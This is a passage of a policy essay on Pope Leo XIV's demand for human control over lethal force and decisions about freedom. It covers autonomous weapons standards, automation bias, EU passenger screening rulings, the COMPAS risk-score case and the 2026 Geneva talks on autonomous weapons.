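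But most of these measures are things states "should" do. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft did not make clear that a weapon without such control should be prohibited. The July 2026 version kept detailed measures on control but, as the ICRC noted, had no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature.

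The July 2024 draft treated a weapon that needed "only nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this as protection against loopholes. The definition in the December 2025 draft has no such sentence, so a government could argue that the rules do not cover a drone at all if its operator approves everything after a glance.

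The position of the word "human" also matters. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the experts in September to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A hostile reader could take that phrase to mean that a person judges while software controls. The delegate also said for the record that the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate went further the following week and told a preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

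The standards give different answers for particular attacks:

| Use of force | Leo | ICRC proposal | Pentagon, 2023 | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon searches an empty, fixed area for enemy soldiers | Forbids | Forbids | Can allow | Can allow |
| Weapon searches for military radars | Probably forbids | Can allow | Can allow | Can allow |
| Weapon picks out a bus because soldiers are using it | Forbids | Forbids | Can allow | Can allow |
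| Gun automatically shoots down a hobby drone carrying a grenade | Allows | Might forbid | Can allow | Can allow |
| Officer approves each name on a software list in seconds | Forbids | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Leo is stricter than the ICRC about radars because people may be operating them. The hobby drone is one of the few cases where the ICRC might be stricter. It came from a shop, so it is arguably military only by use, though one could reply that strapping a grenade to it made it a weapon. Leo's objection to lethal delegation hardly applies because the drone carries nobody.

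The Pentagon and the Geneva draft both allow a machine that finds and attacks people, if its users can obey the law of war. They differ more in procedure. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before commanders may use them, while the draft leaves the form of approval to each government. But the draft names limits on area and duration that a government could not easily explain away as a matter of "appropriate" judgment.

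Leo is the only one in the last row because his rule covers the decision to use force, whatever machine informs it. CSIS suggests narrowing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, its rules could apply to software that does not itself fire weapons.

### When people stop checking

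Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The best-known military examples are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft, killing their crews.

The crew that fired on the British Tornado on 23 March could have held fire, but it lacked informed control. The software had misclassified the jet, and British investigators found that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace. Patriot crews had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

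Ten days later a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order. The people in charge had the authority to prevent the launch, but they lacked effective control because they did not realise they were about to cause it.

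The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles in the war. Two more engagements hit friendly aircraft. A total of 11 is too few to give a reliable error rate, but the Board thought the problem serious enough to recommend more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

Experiments have found the same behaviour in people who were in no danger. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, about 65% of responses followed it, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

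Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer and later had a chance to change it. In between, some received a suggestion described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system.

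Participants who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Harder tasks and lower confidence also mattered. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer a worse reviewer than no course at all. An army would have to train people well past the point at which they start to trust the software too much.

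Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), came closest to testing human review of targets. In two experiments, participants briefly saw aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They identified a target from memory, heard a robot's opinion and then decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before hearing the robot to about 50% afterward, the level expected by chance.

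The participants had reason to defer to the robot, because they had seen each image only briefly and did not know that it was guessing. Their mistakes also killed nobody. None of these experiments measures how often a trained targeting officer with proper intelligence would miss an error. Officers may do better because they know more, or worse because they are tired and their commander wants results. The Patriot crews' training encouraged them to trust the system.

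Distrusting software can also kill people. Before the warship *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computer system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. If the crew had trusted the system more, the 290 people killed might have lived. A good reviewer has to know when to believe the software, which is harder than always believing or always doubting it.

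### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours and one team has to review them all. Working nonstop, the team has about 86 seconds for each target. If ten teams divide the list equally, they have about 14 minutes for each.

An officer can look at one picture and confirm that a building is at the right coordinates in 86 seconds. With 14 minutes, the officer could compare it with older pictures, look for schools and clinics nearby, and ask when someone last updated the record. Some targets need much longer, and others, such as a missile launcher in an empty field, may need less.

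Now assume that 10% of the nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch half of the errors. Both figures are assumptions, not findings about any real campaign. Of the 100 wrong nominations, the reviewers stop 50 and approve 50. If they also approve all 900 correct ones, the force carries out 950 strikes, and one in 19 hits the wrong person or object.

The number of wrong strikes depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they caught 90%, there would be ten wrong strikes, and if they caught 10%, there would be 90. More time helps only if it raises that share. If the errors come from an old database that every team consults, as seems to have happened before the Minab strike, ten teams with 14 minutes each may catch no more errors than one team with 86 seconds.

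Poor review is also hard to detect. A team that approves all 1,000 targets without looking makes the right decision on 900 of them. A careful team that catches half of the 100 errors but mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct targets makes the right decision on 905. The two teams' accuracy is almost identical, even though the careful team prevented 50 wrong strikes.

A test used in airport security could help show whether human control is real. Screening machines sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices. An army could similarly insert targets it knows are wrong and count how many the team rejects, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from attacking them. A government that claims its officers exercise real control could publish the result. If the team rejected only five out of 100, its control would be mostly a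 formality.

### Can people exercise control before the attack?

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that we should look for human control in earlier decisions, not in approval in the final seconds. People can exercise control when they design and test the weapon and when they limit where, for how long and against what it may operate. They can make these decisions calmly, without an enemy missile on the way.

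The argument has force. Suppose the crew of the circling armed aircraft limits it to two attacks, on tanks only, within 30 minutes and ten square kilometres of desert. If those limits hold, the aircraft can make at most two wrong strikes even if its recognition software fails completely, compared with the 50 that the hurried reviewers in the example above let through. Such limits also keep working when the crew is tired or inclined to believe whatever is on the screen.

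The December 2025 draft devotes a part to control across a weapon's life, including legal reviews before use, new reviews after significant modifications, testing in realistic simulations, and training for commanders and operators. States should also prevent automation bias "as much as possible", though the draft does not explain how. Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, likewise argues that oversight must span the entire life cycle and "not just the moment of attack". Her wording adds earlier control to control at the moment of attack, whereas many defenders of the weapons want earlier control to replace it.

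Testing takes more work than it may seem. If a weapon gets through 300 independent trials without choosing a wrong target, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. An enemy can change those conditions by painting his lorries differently or parking them next to ambulances. A software update may also require the engineers to repeat the trials.

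If a commander gives up approval of individual strikes because a weapon has passed rigorous tests, human control depends on those tests, and cutting them weakens it. A week after the June memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked defence secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

Limits can also fail, because they depend on what the crew knew when it set them. Desert that was empty at 9:00 may have a family driving through it at 9:20. Shorter missions reduce this danger, but the December draft sets no maximum duration or area, so a "defined perimeter" could be a single field or half a province.

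The experts also loosened a requirement about understanding. On 3 September their chair said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so his revised text would require only that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) and his later presentation of the final report. Providing a good manual might satisfy the revised wording even if nobody read it, but Leo asks for a person who is actually informed.

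Earlier human control can satisfy him for missile defence guns such as the Phalanx. For other weapons, it works well for assigning responsibility, because an army can record who tested the software, who set the limits and who ordered the launch. It can also be partly effective, since the limits restrict the damage and a crew with a working link can call the weapon back.

Human control fails for lack of information when the target is a person or a vehicle with people inside, because the user may not know the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack, according to the Article 36 comments. The chair in Geneva said on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that officers who have identified a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but that if they give the machine a category, such as tanks, the machine determines which tanks to attack.

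A government could answer that the relevant decision is the launch, and that its officers were fully informed about it. Leo's October sentence may allow this answer, because he did not specify which decision he meant. The encyclical is harder to reconcile with it, since the demand to recognize the other as a person seems to apply to each attack. Paragraph 198 also warns against technology that makes it easier to attack "without seeing the face of human beings", and people who design, test or set limits on a weapon do not see the faces of those it will attack.

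An army could combine the two kinds of control. The crew would restrict the weapon to a small area and a short period, and an officer with enough time and independent information would approve each attack that might kill someone. This would come much closer to Leo's wording, though it would not help when an attack is too fast to review or the enemy has jammed the radio link.

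## What does the demand mean for decisions about a person's freedom?

Leo's rule requires human control over decisions about freedom as well as force, but he asked states to ban only lethal autonomous weapons. Governments could therefore keep using software to screen travellers or assess prisoners, as long as a person really makes the decision. Judges and border officers have less excuse than a missile battery's crew for leaving a decision to a machine, because they seldom have to act within seconds. Their difficulty is usually the number of cases, since an officer cannot spend an hour on each of a million travellers.

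### What a list leaves out

Leo XIV warned about suspect lists and border databases. An entry in one of these may hold little more than a name, a date of birth and an alert. An officer who reads it at a checkpoint sees the alert but often not the reason for it.

The Intercept (2023) reported that the US border agency put Kaji Dousa, a pastor, on a secret list of journalists, lawyers and advocates connected with migrant caravans near San Diego and Tijuana. The government's inspector general later found that the agency had targeted at least 51 US citizens in this operation. For nearly half of the alerts, there was no evidence that the person had been directly involved in anything illegal.

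Officials chose those names, so a rule that only required a person to take part would not have helped Dousa. Better data would not always help either, because a list may identify everyone on it correctly and still be unjust. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reports that India has used its no-fly list to stop Kashmiri journalists from travelling.

Paragraphs 102 to 105 of *Magnifica humanitas* deal with exclusion, opacity and the right to challenge a decision. These issues tend to arise together. If an airline turns a man away and tells him only that "the system" flagged him, he cannot point out that it has confused him with someone of the same name. Leo raised exclusion again in August 2026, when he told Catholic legislators that there is "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and who stays invisible (Hale, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*).

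Leo left room for stricter measures. In October he cited paragraph 104 for the duty to reject some uses of AI when necessary, though he named none in policing or border control. Paragraph 198 also forbids entrusting "irreversible" decisions to machines. An official can reverse a visa refusal, but a long prison sentence would seem to fall under that paragraph because the years served can't be restored. Even then, Leo would be forbidding courts to let a machine pass sentence, and a judge could still consult one.

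### How software picks out an air passenger

Since 2016, an EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about each booking, has required governments to screen everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. The aim is to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The process runs as follows:

1. The airline sends the booking record to a passenger information unit in the EU country where the flight lands or takes off. The record includes the passenger's name, route, contact details, payment details and baggage.
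2. Software compares the record with databases of people whom the police are looking for, and with fixed criteria, which might combine a certain route with a certain way of booking.
3. If something matches, an officer in the unit examines that passenger's record individually.
4. If the officer finds grounds for suspicion, the unit passes the name to the police or another authority, which decides whether to question, search or arrest the passenger.
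5. A passenger who objects can go to court.

The software never detains anyone, but it determines which few passengers an officer will look at.

A Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in June 2022, citing a European Commission review of the screening done in 2018 and 2019. Officers who checked the people the software had flagged found that at least five out of six were wrong matches.

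Even very good software could produce that result. Suppose that a million passengers include 100 serious offenders. The software flags 90 of the offenders and 450 of the 999,900 innocent passengers. It has cleared more than 99.9% of the innocent, yet 450 of the 540 people it flagged, or five in six, are innocent. This happens because innocent passengers outnumber offenders so heavily that a tiny error rate among them leads to more people being flagged than a high success rate among offenders.

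These invented numbers also show why police want the software. A passenger picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being an offender, while a flagged passenger has a one in six chance. That is a good reason for an officer to look again, but not to arrest anyone. The real figure of five in six does not measure how many offenders the software missed or how often the reviewing officers were mistaken.

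The officer in the third step therefore provides most of the protection for innocent passengers. If officers clear 90% of the 450 innocent people and none of the 90 offenders, they pass 135 names to the police, and a third of those people are innocent. If automation bias leads them to clear only half of the innocent people, they pass on 315 names, and five in seven of those people are innocent.

### What the Court demanded

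The CJEU upheld the directive only on condition that governments interpret it narrowly. According to the court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), whether the system is appropriate "depends essentially on the proper functioning" of the human check.

The judges therefore specified what the check must involve. Officers must examine every match individually, using objective criteria, and keep records that others can inspect. They may pass on a name only if there is reasonable suspicion. The police may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone, and if an officer's conclusion differs from that result, they should prefer the officer's conclusion. These requirements are much more precise than Leo's "effective, informed and responsible", and a government that followed them would come close to meeting his rule.

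The Court was stricter than the Pope on one point. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to work out why such a program had flagged a passenger, in which case the officer could not check the reason and the passenger could not contest it. The same concern applies to a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because it can be just as hard to understand. A government could still argue that the ruling's wording permits a frozen model, arguably correctly, since the model does not change its own criteria.

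Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to see all the grounds and evidence, and the passenger must too unless state security is at risk. A legal commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, says the ruling appears to require the authorities to notify people after a match. Without such a duty, a passenger might assume a search was bad luck and never learn that there was anything to challenge.

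The digital rights network EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) called it regrettable that the directive had survived. Human review cannot end the mass surveillance named in the title, because the state still examines the travel records of all 999,900 innocent passengers in the example, however careful the officers are. The Court described the surveillance as "continuous, untargeted and systematic". Leo's warning about databases suggests some sympathy with EDRi, but his rule covers decisions about a person, not the collection of data.

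### Three other European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human step in and contest the result.

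The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation could escape it by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The CJEU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

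The same reasoning would apply to a border officer who nearly always follows an alert. But the regulation does not cover criminal policing, which has its own EU directive with a similar but looser rule, so a court might not apply the SCHUFA reasoning there. Unlike the regulation, Leo's rule has no exception for consent or for decisions authorised by law. But it covers fewer decisions. It would not apply to a refused loan, for example, because that does not involve life, freedom or force.

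Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may not, for example, use AI to rank the residents of a street by how likely they are to steal, based on their jobs, addresses and characters. The Act does allow AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime, so police may use software to help assess a man whom fingerprints already connect to a burglary.

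The Act's duty of human oversight resembles Leo's rule more closely. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including many that police, border agencies and courts use, must design them so that the people in charge can understand each system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, pushed back the deadlines. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for this group as 2 December 2027, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the group includes law enforcement and border management. The duty was therefore already law when Leo spoke in October, but no police force had to follow it yet.

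### A risk score in Wisconsin

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and in its best-known case on the subject, the courts allowed a risk-scoring program's workings to stay secret. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report rated him high on all three of the program's scales. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison.

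Loomis appealed, partly because the company treated its method as a trade secret and he could not find out how it had weighed the facts about him. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis*. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and the scores are based on data about groups. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

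Wisconsin's approach satisfies the loosest reading of Leo's rule because a person made the decision, but it seems to fail the stricter one. A judge warned that the method is secret knows to be careful, but still does not know why the program rated Loomis as dangerous. European judges considered that kind of opacity serious enough to bar self-learning software from passenger screening.

### Are people any better?

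Human decisions about a person's freedom can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Every applicant had a human decision-maker who was accountable for the result, but the result depended heavily on which judge they got.

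Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the most impressive case for software in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a program on records of people arrested in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release before trial. The simulation suggested that the city could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. If the real effect is even half that large, insisting on human judgment keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

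Critics reply that these programs learn from arrests and convictions, which partly reflect where police choose to look. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS answered that black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of reoffending. Both claims can be true, because when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and technical analysis cannot settle that choice.

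The gains may also shrink outside a simulation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment after Virginia judges began receiving risk scores at sentencing. Judges often didn't follow the scores, especially by being lenient with young defendants.

A supporter of automation could say that the judges wasted the benefit, but a judge has to consider blame as well as the likelihood of reoffending, and a risk score measures only the likelihood. Young people are more likely to reoffend but, in most people's view, less to blame for what they do. The need to consider blame justifies Leo's rule here better than a general trust in human judgment, which the Miami figures do little to support.

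His rule would also let courts use software to check judges. A program could warn the judge who grants 5% of asylum claims that colleagues grant far more in similar cases, and prompt the judge for written reasons. It could also warn the judge who grants 88%, since the figures alone do not show which judge is wrong.

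## What did governments decide in Geneva?

Leo addressed his request about weapons to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, 17 days after his speech. Just before 5am on 21 November, after an all-night session, the treaty's 128 parties agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will have any legal force. A large majority, including the Holy See, had wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty.

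### How one government can stop the rest

The parties decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. The rule also applies to procedure, so an objection to the agenda can delay a meeting before anyone has discussed weapons.

A new treaty under the CCW would be a protocol, which binds only the parties that formally accept it. Russia and the United States could therefore have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. A government that blocks the talks stops other countries from making rules for themselves, probably because it expects those rules to make its own weapons harder to justify or sell.

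Supporters of a treaty have the same veto, but it is much less useful to them than to a government that would be content with no result. Ireland or the Holy See could have rejected the weak text on 21 November. However, the expert group had finished its three years of work in September, so a refusal would probably have left the CCW with no talks on autonomous weapons.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing explosives left after a war. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that Russia, India and the United States doubted the need for a new treaty on autonomous weapons at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Switzerland's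 disarmament ambassador warned then that the technology might overtake the talks.

### What was on the table

Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the Holy See Mission (2025) strongly supported his call at a UN meeting in New York. By March 2026 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, was saying that states would realistically miss the deadline. He told Al-Monitor (2026) that the November conference could still launch negotiations, but that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if it did not.

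In August Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross committee, therefore renewed a joint appeal they had first made three years earlier, but asked for less. They urged states to "seize this moment" and decide to start negotiations that Guterres had once hoped would be finished by then. Silverman reports that they said the gap between what the technology can do and what the law restrains had widened. They also objected, as Tomasi had earlier, to designing weapons that make it easier to wage war.

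The expert group finished in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the group's final report significantly watered down but says it left options open for November. It adds that a record number of states now support negotiations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on international law, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents and credited Brazil, Ireland and Norway with leading the other side.

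On 22 October, eight days before Leo spoke, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their proposal, experts would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists Italy, France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico among the 50.

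### The Holy See's paper

The Holy See's position paper is dated 19 November, the fourth of the conference's five days. Little in it probably surprised the delegates, because Vatican diplomats had asked for a moratorium and a binding treaty in 2024. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that they repeated the call for a moratorium in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, another UN forum in Geneva.

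The paper asks states for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. It also asks them to prohibit weapons that "target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the moratorium would last while governments negotiated a binding treaty, which would ban these two kinds of weapons and regulate the rest.

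The Holy See's wording is more precise than anything Leo said on 30 October, when he encouraged steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons without defining them. Its ban on targeting people matches the Red Cross proposal and would cover a drone that hunts individuals. Its ban based on expected casualties is much harder to apply. Unlike the law of war's proportionality rule, that ban does not require weighing expected deaths against military advantage.

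If "accidental" casualties include the soldiers operating a radar, the paper's wording would ban nearly every weapon that seeks out radars near a manned position. If they include only civilians, such weapons would still be illegal near most towns. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles over a city may also drop debris on someone's house, and the Holy See presumably does not want to ban such guns. Its diplomats would need to tighten the wording before other governments could put it in a treaty.

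According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), the paper argues, as Leo does in *Magnifica humanitas*, that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation. The Holy See applied this to the law of war, saying that judging proportionality and distinguishing fighters from civilians require human virtues that no machine can exercise. During the week of the conference, Cardinal Czerny said in Sofia that the Pope considers just war theory superseded. InfoVaticana notes that the paper takes no side in that dispute. It asks only that the decision to take a life be made by a person who can answer for it.

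The Holy See also warned that "unforeseen interactions" between the algorithms of opposing sides could cause a rapid and uncontrollable escalation. For example, if two countries stationed autonomous drones along a border, one drone might turn sharply to avoid a bird. The other side's software could classify the turn as an attack and fire, and the first side's drones could fire back. Dozens of exchanges could follow before an officer on either side understood what had happened. Leo did not make this argument on 30 October. It may appeal more to generals than the argument from conscience, because accepting it does not require agreeing with the Pope about what moral judgment is.

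The paper also makes it clearer that the Vatican wants human "control", not just the "oversight" in the English text of Leo's October address. In Geneva the Holy See repeated the encyclical's stronger wording. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports that the Holy See also said relying too much on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgment even under formal supervision, and that speed and efficiency must not be the overriding criteria for irreversible decisions.

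In his fifth consideration, Leo called for international institutions without naming any. In the paper, the Holy See named one, reviving its diplomats' 2021 proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, which would supervise how such systems develop. The Holy See also defined "disarm" in a way closer to the word's ordinary meaning than the encyclical's definition. To disarm, it explained, is to accept that states should hold back some technical capabilities, or limit them jointly, if they threaten human dignity and peace.

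### Where governments stood

Seven countries led the campaign for a binding treaty, which they wanted to negotiate within a year: Brazil, Mexico and Panama in Latin America, Austria, Belgium and Ireland in Europe, and New Zealand. Brazil's delegate told the conference on the Wednesday that armies were already using these weapons and that governments were late in making rules.

The best-known measure of their support is Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the week. The legal news service JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its members. A few weeks earlier, the Red Cross had counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. The 98 may include states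 that are only open to negotiating, so the higher figure does not show that governments changed their minds.

The United States preferred non-binding norms. It largely wanted to let each state impose its own controls under existing law, and proposed a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed that timetable and told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. American delegates also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. The presidents may well have agreed on the principle, but the United States remained reluctant to make it binding.

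Russia argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that it also cited an earlier Russian paper, which said the experts must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Much of Russia's resistance was procedural. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference on its opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The Guardian described Russia's conduct as "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics", and diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Those diplomats were frustrated and were describing an opponent in the talks, but other reporters in Geneva also described Russian delay.

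China, Iran and Ukraine all expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to have one. Saying so commits a government to little before anyone has agreed on a definition. Ukraine's drones already finish attacks by themselves when jamming cuts the radio link, but Ukraine could still sign a protocol that allowed a drone to follow a target its pilot had marked.

The European position is less clear. The Guardian reported that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to have one, but also that Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, resisted new binding law and wanted a non-binding agreement. Britain's position seems consistent, since it had not joined the Irish statement in October, but France and Germany had. They may have wanted negotiations to begin without committing themselves to a binding result, or they may have changed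 their position during the week.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November. By that evening the talks were set to run over and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several countries that are not parties to the treaty, in what the Guardian called a rare protest.

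The final argument was over the verb "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the substitution to the news agency AFP, but attributed the objection only to "some countries".

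| | Task | Timetable | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's original goal | Conclude a treaty | By the end of 2026 | Binding |
| Irish-led proposal, October 2026 | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Binding |
| US preference | Agree on norms | Five years | Non-binding |
| Mandate of 21 November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2027 and 2028 | Undecided |

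The word "instrument" in that mandate leaves more room for a weak result than "elaborate" does, because an instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention also had instructions to elaborate a text, and it produced a binding treaty, but its instructions specified a convention.

The Group of Governmental Experts will draft the text and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because decisions are made by consensus, a government that dislikes a provision can object during the drafting and again when the parties decide on the text's legal status. Russia could therefore block a ban on targeting people at either stage.

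Even if the parties adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, it would not take effect quickly. They adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in 2031.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, but JURIST and the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo also name the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Because Russia objected so firmly, no other government had to show whether it would have blocked the word "negotiate" alone. The United States could therefore appear constructive and still leave with a text that did not commit it to a treaty.

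### Progress or delay?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Thöni told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Holy See had proposed the same two-level structure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

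The Swiss view has some merit. The expert group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The group now has to write the instrument, and every party, including Russia and the United States, has accepted that task. A finished draft with a clear ban would be harder to ignore than a list of elements, even if nobody had yet agreed to be bound by it.

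The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the text watered down and said it delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision postponed the problem for another two years. Max Tegmark, whose institute had helped to organise the Pope's meeting three weeks earlier, complained that states had agreed only to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

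The critics have the stronger argument. The new mandate provides for more drafting, but the experts had already spent three years producing draft text. The main obstacle was that a few military powers had not agreed to be bound by it, and the parties have put off that question until the drafting ends. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. His Swiss colleague had given almost the same warning in 2021.

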